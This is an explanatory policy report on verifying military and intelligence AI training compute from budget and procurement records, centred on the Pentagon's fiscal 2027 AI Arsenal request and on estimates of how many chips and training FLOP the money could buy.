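# Verifying National Military and Intelligence AI Training Compute Through Reporting and Procurement Records

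## What counts as military AI training compute, and who wants to verify it

Military AI training compute is the computing used to train artificial intelligence models for a state's armed forces and intelligence services. Governments pay for it partly through their own computing centers and partly through technology companies, and they keep much of the detail secret. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War) announced, through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcement did not give the amount of computing, which is the gap examined here.

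Verifying military training compute means checking a claim about it, such as "this ministry has trained no model above a certain size", against evidence. Spending records are a natural place to start, because large-scale computing is expensive and states keep accounts even for secret programs. How useful those records are depends on what the verifier is trying to count.

### The quantities

An AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, and training is the long calculation that sets them. Software repeatedly feeds the model a batch of data, measures its errors and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that calculation. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, whereas FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed.

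The work runs on AI chips, processors that do a great many of these operations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that came out in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. States and companies own a mixture of chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents: a chip with twice the H100's speed counts as two. Real training runs never reach the peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and 30 to 50 percent is typical for a large, well-run job. Put together:

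training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × running time in seconds

Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent utilization for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Budgets rarely include utilization or running time, and they often omit the number of chips too.

Running a finished model is called inference. A soldier types a question, the model produces an answer, and the parameters stay as they were. The same chips can do both jobs, so a hall full of them doesn't settle which one they are doing. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word), and the cost of inference at two. US Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter to the Secretary of Defense, Warren (2026), quoted the Pentagon's own figures for AI use: 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five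 months. Suppose that means 50 million prompts of a thousand tokens each, put to a model with 100 billion parameters. The total is then 10²² FLOP, which the ten thousand chips above could get through in under an hour at the same utilization. (The Pentagon also counted hundreds of thousands of agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, and those could add a lot more.)

The other distinction that matters is between training from scratch and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. By the same rule of thumb, training that 100-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 26 days on ten thousand H100s. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens of military reports takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or two days on a hundred H100s. These examples are invented, and some kinds of further training take far more compute, especially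 reinforcement learning, where the model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. But the gap of more than a thousandfold is realistic, so a state could adapt a very capable model to secret purposes using too little compute to show up in any budget line.

A good deal of the spending on AI for secret data pays for something other than training. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how US agencies use retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds relevant documents in a secure library, gives them to a commercial model along with the analyst's question, and can wipe the exchange when the session ends. The model is not trained on the documents. One founder in the business told German that it was "probably a $2 billion market", so anyone who mistook these contracts for training contracts would greatly overestimate how much training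 the agencies buy.

It is more useful to count training as military only when a state orders or pays for it to make a model for its military or intelligence services than to count every operation behind any model a soldier uses. Since the US armed forces now use versions of the leading commercial models, the broader definition would include most of the industry's training, and the total would be a poor measure of the state's own effort. Under the narrower definition, if a run starts from a copy of a commercial model, only the added operations count. The base model should still have its own entry, because the added operations may be tiny even though the state gets all of the base model's capabilities.

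### Three ways to hold compute

The simplest case is a state that owns its machines. The purchase appears in the accounts as equipment, often along with a building and a power supply, and a budget document or tender may give the number of chips. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for its "AI Arsenal" fits this case, because an official quoted in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) called it "government-owned" infrastructure.

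A company can also own and run machines that it reserves for the state. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Oracle says it operates ten cloud regions (groups of data centers) dedicated to the US government and its customers, some of them for top-secret work. In July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, and the defense contractor Leidos announced a similar arrangement. They will run CoreWeave's cloud inside data centers accredited to handle secret intelligence, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). Such arrangements appeal to the Pentagon because it can use existing secure clouds instead of building its own, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. For a verifier, this means that the chips are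 included in the company's capital spending and the chipmaker's sales, while the state records only a fee for a service.

Finally, a state can rent time on commercial computers shared with other customers. Secrecy rules out most classified work on these machines, but a supplier could still use them to build the base model or run trials on unclassified data. The cost then appears in a cloud bill alongside storage and networking, or is included in a fixed price that also covers engineers and software. OpenAI's 2025 award is an example of such a fixed price. It was an other transaction agreement, a type of US contract outside the ordinary procurement rules that the military often uses for prototypes. The award's value was $200 million, and the Pentagon obligated (legally committed itself to pay) $1,999,998 at signing. Neither figure can be converted into a number of chips.

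### The plan to train on classified data

A plan that became public in March 2026 shows how a military AI model might be trained without a hardware purchase. MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified information. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of the company's model would be placed in an accredited data center and trained there on the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test the idea on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

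This would be a change because, as The Decoder noted, large language models on classified networks had until then only processed secret data, not trained on it, and earlier training contracts had covered older image-recognition models. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely partners. It also relayed a warning from Aalok Mehta, a former policy lead at Google and OpenAI, that a single model used across the department could reveal secrets to personnel without the clearance for them. If the Pentagon responds by training a separate model for each clearance level, verifiers will have to find several small runs instead of one.

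A run like this could be hard to spot in the accounts. The model already exists, and so may the data center, which could belong to a cloud company that has been billing the government for years. Nobody needs to order new chips. The run might appear as a few days of heavier use on an invoice, or as one of many tasks under an existing fixed-price agreement.

As of early October 2026, there is no public confirmation that a training run on classified data has taken place, or that the Pentagon has given up the plan. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their technology on its classified networks, which involves using models but not necessarily training them. A military version of ChatGPT followed at the end of the summer. It handles sensitive but unclassified information,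 and Fortune (2026) reported that it will not use that data to train its models. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that about 90 percent of the move from Anthropic's models to other suppliers' was complete, but this also concerns the use of models.

The nearest thing to a trace is in contract papers released through a lawsuit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found that one version of OpenAI's agreement listed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company had to deliver. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this version was a draft. The later agreement of February 27, which covers classified networks, has the same heading, but the government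 blacked out all the text beneath it. "Refinement" could well mean fine-tuning, but it could also mean changing the instructions and filters around a model without changing its parameters, which would use no training compute. The agreement also came before the March report, so it can't show that the plan went ahead.

### From money to a training run

To support a claim about training with a spending figure, a verifier has to establish five things in sequence, and no ordinary record covers all five.

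| Link | Records that can establish it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Budget request, appropriation, obligation | What the money bought |
| Contract | Award notice, text of the agreement | Whether the supplier delivered |
| Delivered chips | Invoices, delivery receipts, shipping data | Whether anyone installed them |
| Working cluster | Inspections, power use, satellite images | Whether it trains models, runs them or stands idle |
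| Training run | Logs of the jobs on the cluster, the developer's own records | Whether the logs are complete and genuine |

Terms within the same row can also mean different things. A budget request is what a government asks for, an appropriation is what the legislature grants, and an obligation is what an agency has legally committed to pay. A tender notice invites bids, and an award notice names the winner. The amount of money can shrink at each step, and a signed contract may still produce nothing.

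The links can have different owners. If the state buys its own machines, all five may lie within one ministry. In the plan for classified training, the state's money and the contract lead to a company's cluster, and the state's accounts show no delivery. An agency could also fine-tune a freely available model on its own chips without naming the run in any contract. Nvidia's agreement with the Pentagon centers on its Nemotron models, which TechSpot noted customers can inspect and modify.

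### Who is checking, and how wrong they can be

A legislator or government auditor with a security clearance has, in principle, the best access to the evidence. They can ask for secret budget annexes, unredacted contracts and invoices, and an auditor with enough authority can also ask for the cluster's job logs, which record how many chips ran for how long. They need to establish, with little error, whether the money bought what the legislature approved and how much of the computing went into training. An auditor who can't reconcile payments to within a few percent has found a problem, and the logs should allow an estimate of training compute that is accurate to within perhaps 20 percent.

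In practice, access depends on the agency. Warren wrote in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of the eight agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems, and she asked for the full contract terms by July 20. Her ten numbered questions covered surveillance, autonomous weapons, the choice of suppliers and model testing, but not how much computing the agreements pay for or whether they include training. Even a complete answer might therefore have left the amount of training unknown, and legislators who care about compute will have to ask about it explicitly.

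An outside researcher works from published budgets, procurement notices, company statements and disclosures compelled by law, which can be slow. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reported that a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages on the four 2025 awards, many of them heavily redacted. Only one contract in the set covered deployment on classified networks. It was also not always clear whether a document was a final contract, which was all The Intercept had requested. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed OpenAI document was final, then withdrew the confirmation.

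A researcher can tolerate large errors because the public question is usually whether a military trains big models from scratch, adapts commercial ones or only uses them. In the example above, the first two differ by a factor of 1,500, so an estimate that is off by a factor of three, or even ten, is still accurate enough to distinguish them. It can't support a claim that one country's military has 30 percent more training compute than another's.

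A foreign treaty partner is in the hardest position. This is a state that has agreed with a rival to limit or disclose AI training and wants to know whether the rival complies. It can read the same public records as the researcher, and it also has its own intelligence services and any inspection rights the treaty grants. Those rights might include compute accounting (checking that reported workloads add up to what the declared chips could have done). But the rival writes its own budgets and contract notices, and a government that meant to cheat would leave out the relevant purchases. The treaty partner therefore has to allow for deliberate omission, while the researcher usually worries about honest mistakes in the records.

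A treaty partner must also judge error differently, by the absolute amount of computing that might be hidden. Suppose a rival holds a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. The other 50,000 chips, at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, could still perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the ten-thousand-chip run described earlier. If the treaty prohibits secret runs of that size, accounting for 95 percent is not enough. But a partner that treats every missing chip as a violation will eventually accuse a state that has only kept poor inventories. If the treaty also covers fine-tuning, which may need only a hundred chips for two days, no achievable precision in counting chips would be enough, and the partner would have to inspect what the declared clusters are running.

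## What defence and intelligence budgets reveal

A budget is often the earliest public evidence of military computing, because a defense ministry has to ask the legislature for money before it can sign a large contract. But budgets are easy to misread. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 (the year that began on October 1, 2026) includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, and journalists who read the budget documents disagreed about the total and what the money would buy. The Pentagon's own budget books clear up most of the confusion, though it helps to know how they work.

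### Four kinds of money

Congress grants money by purpose, and the Pentagon divides its budget request the same way. Procurement money buys finished equipment. Research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) money pays for designing and testing things that aren't ready to buy. Construction money pays for buildings, and operation and maintenance money covers running costs such as civilian salaries, electricity, repairs and rented services. Each kind has its own summary book. The Pentagon sends the RDT&E book, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), to the oversight committees with the president's budget and posts it online, according to its preface. Longer justification books describe what each budget line is for.

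A single cluster can draw on all four kinds of funding. An agency that wants its own machines to train models on secret data buys the chips with procurement money, builds the hall with construction money, and pays for power and technicians with operating money. The research budget may cover the team that prepares the data and trains a first experimental model. If the agency rents the chips instead, the entire bill can come from operating money and won't appear in the procurement book.

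The procurement book alone omits much of the cost, but adding up every budget line with "AI" in its name would wrongly count salaries and construction as spending on chips. Standard references don't necessarily help. The Congressional Research Service (2026) publishes a review of the Pentagon's request for weapons and related programs, but it covers only procurement and research funds, leaving out the construction and operating funds that pay to house and sustain the equipment.

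Older purchases are even harder to find. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials complain that the department has been buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of AI chips on an ad hoc basis. Those chips are presumably spread across many years' budgets, under the lines of whichever programs needed them. A total for the new AI lines therefore leaves out the computing the Pentagon already has.

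### The lines behind the $46 billion

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, including $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, which Congress grants through its regular annual bills. The other $350 billion is "mandatory" money, which the Pentagon wants Congress to provide through a separate reconciliation bill. Janes explains that such a bill can avoid a Senate filibuster because it needs only a simple majority. All of the $46 billion is in the mandatory part.

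A table at the end of the mandatory overview breaks the request down by account and agency. The $46 billion is the sum of the first three lines below. The other two are also for AI, but the Pentagon lists them separately.

| Name of the line | Kind of money and agency | Request | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major Equipment, OSD | Procurement, Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) | $29.5 billion | Secure data centers, and the first chips and supercomputers inside them |
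| Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure | Procurement, Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | $4.2 billion | Part of the $46 billion program, with no separate description in the overview |
| Defense Information Systems Agency | Operation and maintenance, DISA | $12.3 billion | The same |
| Multi-Domain Joint Operations | Research, OSD | $2.4 billion | "AI-Enabled Deterrence"; details classified |
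| Alpha-1 Development Activities | Research, OSD | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |

The names in the left-hand column can mislead. The biggest line doesn't mention AI, and the $12.3 billion is in the general operating line of DISA, the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. Someone who searched the procurement summary for "artificial intelligence" would find the $4.2 billion and could easily take it for the whole program. That seems to have happened in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, which treated $4.2 billion as the price of the Pentagon's independent AI infrastructure, though it is about 9 percent of the program. The article correctly reported that the line had received no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and that all of the new request depends on reconciliation.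 It also noted that the procurement summary doesn't name an agency to manage the money, but the table in the mandatory overview does.

The justification book for the biggest line, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Budget Estimates* (2026), gives two very different figures for the same request. The summary pages put Major Equipment at $30.7 billion, but the detailed table a few pages later gives $213 million because it leaves out mandatory funding. That table also lists "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal Strategy Development" with a request of zero. A researcher who copied the figure from the detailed table would understate the request by a factor of 144.

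That table's forecasts for later years range from $135 million to $438 million a year through fiscal 2031. These amounts are for everything in the line, and they are clearly too small to cover a second purchase on the scale of the first. If the Pentagon wants to replace the chips when they age, it will need money from somewhere else.

### What the $29.5 billion covers

Press reports differed in scope partly because the Pentagon uses one name for two sums. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026), the general guide to the budget, uses "sovereign AI Arsenal" for the whole $46 billion. The justification book uses "AI Arsenal initiative" for the $29.5 billion alone, as does the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* correctly reported the narrower sum. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti went through the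 budget documents in May 2026 and correctly reported the larger total and its three parts.

RIA Novosti and DefenseScoop differed on what the $29.5 billion would buy. DefenseScoop correctly wrote that it was for data centers and chips together. According to the justification book, the money pays for the "concurrent construction" of hardened data centers at several sites, all approved for handling secret intelligence, and for buying and installing the first chips and supercomputers in them. RIA Novosti assigned all of the $29.5 billion to supercomputers and AI chips, and the $12.3 billion to building and upgrading data centers.

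The construction accounts support the same conclusion. The $350 billion mandatory request contains only $407 million for military construction, all of it for Golden Dome, the planned missile defense system. (Repairs and military housing have their own lines.) So the Pentagon apparently intends to build the AI data centers with procurement money, and a researcher who looked for them under military construction in this request would find none.

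The purpose of the other $16.5 billion is less certain. RIA Novosti wrote that the $4.2 billion would go to modular data centers, cabling and encryption devices. This is plausible and may come from DISA's own justification books, but the mandatory overview describes only the $46 billion as a whole. RIA Novosti's account of the $12.3 billion is more doubtful. Operating money can pay for repairs and upgrades, but it isn't the usual way to fund major new buildings, and the overview also mentions capacity that contractors would own and operate. If much of the $12.3 billion is for renting that capacity, it would pay for computing time on chips the government doesn't own.

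DefenseScoop made a smaller error when it reported that the AI Arsenal money would also set up a National Security Investment Fund. The fund is a separate $1 billion request in the same Major Equipment line. The justification for the line describes both in one paragraph, which may explain the error. Anyone calculating the AI Arsenal amount from the line's $30.7 billion total has to subtract the fund and the $213 million of ordinary programs.

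None of the books divides the $29.5 billion between buildings and chips or gives a number of chips. The Pentagon publishes quantities for many other purchases. In the same table, the Army requests $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each, but the quantity column is blank for the AI lines. Any estimate of how much compute $29.5 billion could buy therefore has to start with an assumption about the cost of the buildings.

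Estimating training compute from the $46 billion would require another assumption, about how much of the computing is for training. The overview says that regional computing centers in the United States and abroad would support a "strategic training core" as well as operations alongside the military's regional commands, and that containers of computing equipment would go to forces in the field. "Training" here probably means training models, although in a military budget it could also mean training personnel. The containers are more likely to run finished models. The armed forces would also share the infrastructure with other users. The general guide includes the intelligence agencies, and an official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would be essential to AI across the federal government. The $46 billion is best read as a ceiling on what this program could spend on training military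 and intelligence models. The actual share is unknown.

The Pentagon's guide to the budget gives a larger figure, $58.5 billion. It describes this in one place as an investment in AI and in another as an investment in both AI and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The listed parts are the $46 billion, $6.8 billion for building AI into existing systems, $2.3 billion for two command systems and $2.2 billion for AI research. These add up to $57.3 billion, so about $1.2 billion has no description. Only the $46 billion and perhaps some of the research money are relevant to training compute.

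### What Congress had done with the request

When the Congressional Research Service updated its review of the request in early September 2026, Congress had passed neither the bill that authorizes defense programs for fiscal 2027 nor the one that appropriates the money. Three committees had finished their own versions, which the review compares with the request line by line. The review lists the $29.5 billion request for the AI Arsenal but leaves every other column in that row blank.

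Those blanks reflect the committees' focus on the discretionary request, which has no money for the AI Arsenal, and don't mean that they rejected the program. The program depends on a reconciliation bill whose prospects were unclear, and MeriTalk called the Pentagon's approach a major gamble. Some members of Congress supported using reconciliation for defense again. Others objected, including Ken Calvert, chair of the House subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill. At an April hearing, he told Air Force officials that he would put their priorities in the regular budget or a supplemental request.

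Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave two reasons for seeking mandatory money: the department wanted it for one-time increases, and it wanted more freedom over when to commit the money. That freedom makes purchases harder to date. For example, the Pentagon can sign contracts using money from the previous reconciliation law, which President Trump signed in July 2025, until September 30, 2029. The general guide calls the AI Arsenal a "multi-year" investment, so even if Congress grants the full $46 billion, it should not be counted as one year's spending.

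Reconciliation also leaves fewer public records of how money is allocated. With a regular spending bill, Congress publishes an explanatory statement that ties the money to budget lines. It published none with the 2025 law, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the law granted money for broad purposes and specific weapons instead of for the usual accounts. The Department of War's *FY 2026 Mandatory Funding Allocation Plan* (2026) later provided the detail, covering 260 subsections of the law. If Congress funds the AI Arsenal in the same way, the public may again have to rely on the department's own account of where the money went.

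Even the total for the 2025 law varies by document. The allocation plan gives $152.3 billion for the Pentagon, the general guide to the 2027 budget gives $153.3 billion, and the explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 defense bill, posted on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website, gives $156.2 billion. The figures may well cover slightly different things, but they differ by up to $3.9 billion, nearly as much as the Sovereign AI Infrastructure line.

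### What secrecy removes

The $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" is a partly visible secret program. Its amount, account and budget line are public, but the only public description of its purpose is that it will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and further details are available only to people with a clearance. The money could pay for a large training cluster or for no chips at all. Other programs are less visible because the Pentagon merges them into lines called "Classified Programs", which show the total for a service or agency but not how many programs share it.

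Congress also classifies its changes to these programs. The fiscal 2026 explanatory statement has detailed public tables for ordinary programs, but adjustments to classified programs are in a classified annex. The public tables wouldn't show whether legislators had doubled the funding for a secret cluster or cancelled it.

Intelligence budgets are published in even less detail. US law requires the government to publish one figure for the National Intelligence Program, which covers the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other civilian and national-level agencies. It was $76.5 billion for fiscal 2024. The Pentagon publishes a second figure for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports forces in the field. It was $29.8 billion for the same year. Much of the national program's money is inside the defense budget, partly under uninformative names. The Air Force's budget has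 for years included a "pass-through" of roughly $40 billion that the Air Force doesn't control and that outside analysts generally believe is mostly intelligence funding. Adding the published intelligence totals to the defense total therefore counts a lot of money twice.

A single budget total is almost useless for detecting computing purchases. The national program's budget grew by $4.8 billion between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2024. The published figure would be the same whether an agency used part of that increase to buy a billion-dollar AI cluster, paid for one by retiring a satellite, or bought no cluster.

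### The leaked budget of 2013

The one good public view of what makes up such a total comes from a leak. In August 2013 The Washington Post reported on the US intelligence agencies' secret budget request for fiscal 2013, which it had obtained from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. After consulting officials about the risks, the Post published only 17 of the summary volume's 178 pages, along with its own charts of the spending.

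The documents broke the $52.6 billion request down by agency, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. They also divided the money by function, such as collecting, processing and analyzing data, and gave staff numbers and goals for particular programs. In 2014 the Post used other documents from Snowden to report on an NSA research program called "Penetrating Hard Targets". Its budget was $79.7 million, about 0.15 percent of the published total, and part of the money was for work toward a quantum computer that could break codes.

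The secret budget is detailed enough that an AI training program would appear in it, and a legislator or auditor with the right clearance could presumably find one by name. This is the best argument for giving budget checks to cleared insiders. But they would still need more than the budget to work out how much compute a program used. The Snowden papers mostly covered money, staff and aims, and nobody can tell how long a research program's machines ran from the fact that it cost $79.7 million. A fine-tuning run that needs a hundred chips for two days would be too small to have its own line even in the secret budget.

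The leak also predates the boom in large AI models, so it can't show what the agencies spend on AI chips now. There has been no comparable disclosure of a US intelligence budget since.

### Britain and China

Britain publishes one total, the Single Intelligence Account, for its three main agencies: MI5 (domestic security), MI6 (foreign intelligence) and GCHQ (signals intelligence and cyber security). The total is a few billion pounds a year and excludes Defence Intelligence, which is part of the Ministry of Defence and draws on the defence budget. GCHQ seems the most likely of these bodies to need a large cluster, but its share of the total is secret, so outsiders can't make even the rough breakdown by agency that the 2013 leak allowed for the United States.

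Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees more. It examines the agencies' spending and publishes reports in which asterisks replace the sensitive figures. By law, the prime minister can have material removed from a report if publishing it would harm the agencies' work, and the committee must state whether anything has been removed. The asterisks at least show researchers that a figure exists and that somebody outside the agencies has looked at it, although that scrutiny may not have been close. In recent years the committee has complained that it has too few staff and that the Cabinet Office, part of the government it oversees, controls its resources.

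China publishes its total defence budget but very little detail about how it is divided. For 2024 the central government announced a budget of about 1.67 trillion yuan, or roughly $230 billion. The most detailed official breakdown in recent years is in a 2019 policy paper, which divided spending from 2010 to 2017 into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment accounted for 41 percent of spending in 2017. The breakdown had no line for computing, and "training" in that paper means exercises for soldiers.

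Outside estimates of China's actual military spending are much higher than the official figure. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put it at $314 billion for 2024, including items it believes the official figure omits, such as the paramilitary police and some military research and development. In its 2024 report to Congress on China's military, the Pentagon estimated that Beijing spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces, or about $330 billion to $450 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute estimated $711 billion for 2022, largely by adjusting for lower wages and prices in China. That adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay but much less for AI chips, which aren't cheaper just because local wages are low.

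Research money is the most important omission for anyone looking for compute. If a state laboratory trains a model for the armed forces with money from a science budget, the defense total won't include it. The estimates are also far too rough to reveal a computing program. The Pentagon's range for China is $120 billion wide, more than twice the entire $46 billion US request, so nobody could tell from the estimate whether China has a program of that size.

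### What US auditors found

Even US government auditors, who can see far more than the published budget documents, have found the Pentagon's records incomplete. Congress told the Pentagon to inventory its AI work. In February 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that this inventory listed at least 685 projects as of April 2021. It left out classified projects and those funded with operation and maintenance money.

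Today, a list with the same rules would omit the $12.3 billion that DISA has requested, because it is operating money, and could omit the $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence, because the details are secret. It would also miss most rented computing. A count of projects is a poor guide to compute anyway, since one project may be a small maintenance tool and another a large training run.

In a second report, in March 2022, GAO criticized the process behind the inventory. Pentagon officials replied that later phases would address the limitations, including the missing classified work. GAO found that they had no overall plan listing all the steps and deadlines for this, and recommended that they write one. The Pentagon has not released a complete inventory, so outside researchers can't check whether the later phases fixed the problems. Someone with a clearance could ask for the current version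 and compare it with the classified budget, which would be more useful than counting the projects again.

The Pentagon's ordinary accounts have a related weakness. Independent auditors have declined to give an opinion on its consolidated financial statements every year since the first full audit in 2018, because the department couldn't give them enough reliable evidence. It still has trouble keeping track of government property that contractors hold, which would include any government-owned chips in a company's data center. Its 2027 budget request includes $1.7 billion for audit-related spending, with the aim of getting a clean opinion by the end of 2028. The failed audits mean that even a cleared auditor can't yet assume that the Pentagon's own list of its chips would be complete, though they don't show that money or equipment has disappeared.

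## Converting spending into an estimate of training compute

If the Pentagon pays about what technology companies pay, the $29.5 billion it has requested for the AI Arsenal would buy roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents and the buildings to put them in. How much training those chips would do is much less certain, and reasonable assumptions give answers more than 150 times apart. Both estimates come from a two-step calculation:

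chips = budget × share spent on computing hardware ÷ installed cost per H100-equivalent

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds × share of time spent on training

The installed cost covers the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them. It excludes the building, which the share in the first step has already removed. The second step is the usual formula for a training run, except that the seconds cover a whole period rather than a single run, and the last term is the share of the cluster's capacity that goes to training.

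A round example helps check the second step. Suppose 100,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, spend 90 days (7.8 million seconds) on a single training run at 40 percent utilization. They would perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a realistic total for a leading commercial model. The largest run recorded by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Newer models may well have passed it without this being publicly known, since developers often keep the number secret.

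### Where the inputs come from

The best public source for hardware costs is Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database. It estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Servers and networking account for $26 billion (68 percent), and the building, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. Epoch AI modeled these costs for a typical site owned by a large US cloud company and running Nvidia's GB200 systems, so costs at a real site may differ.

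Converting gigawatts to chips also requires an estimate of chips per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, has 946 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 1.112 million H100s, or about 1,175 per megawatt. At $26 million of hardware per megawatt, each H100-equivalent costs about $22,000 installed. The $26 million figure looks reasonable compared with the first Colossus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion and that it needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. That is about $23 million per megawatt, or somewhat more if the 300 megawatts include cooling.

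Estimates of the total cost per gigawatt still differ substantially. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein put it at about $35 billion, while Nvidia had told investors $50 billion to $60 billion. The cost of computing capacity also depends on the chip generation. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a megawatt can power about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s. At the same hardware cost per megawatt, each H100-equivalent costs $38,000 with H100s and $21,500 with GB200s.

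Dividing the budget by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number of chips, because that price leaves out the servers and the network. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, and a GB200 delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI, which works out at less than $15,000 per H100-equivalent. A verifier who used that price would overestimate the number of chips by about half.

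Recent evidence suggests that 40 percent utilization is near the top of what developers achieve. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI was getting about 11 percent from around 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, whose chips have slower connections than the H100. They assumed much less for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts at tasks uses the chips less efficiently.

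An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use 8-bit numbers for training. The estimates below use the 16-bit speed, so they could be too low by up to a factor of two. They also assume a 90-day training run, as in the reference case. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

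The remaining unknown is the share of a cluster's time that goes to training, and the only guide is what civilian companies do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on inference that year, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports, so about 60 percent went to R&D. But much of R&D is experiments, and Denain and Wu found that the final runs, which produce the released models, accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D computing costs at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If half of a cluster's time goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, the final runs get 5 percent of the cluster's time.

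### The $29.5 billion request

The central case below assumes that 60 percent of the money goes to hardware. This is close to Bernstein's split and a little below Epoch AI's, to allow for the cost of secure buildings. The resulting $17.7 billion buys about 800,000 H100-equivalents at $22,000 each. If these run for 90 days at 30 percent utilization, with half of that time used for training, they provide 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute.

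| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on computing hardware | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Installed cost per H100-equivalent | $33,000 | $22,000 | $15,000 |
| Utilization | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of time spent on training | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| **If the sum covers buildings and chips:** chips | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |
| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
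| **If the whole sum is for hardware:** chips | 890,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |
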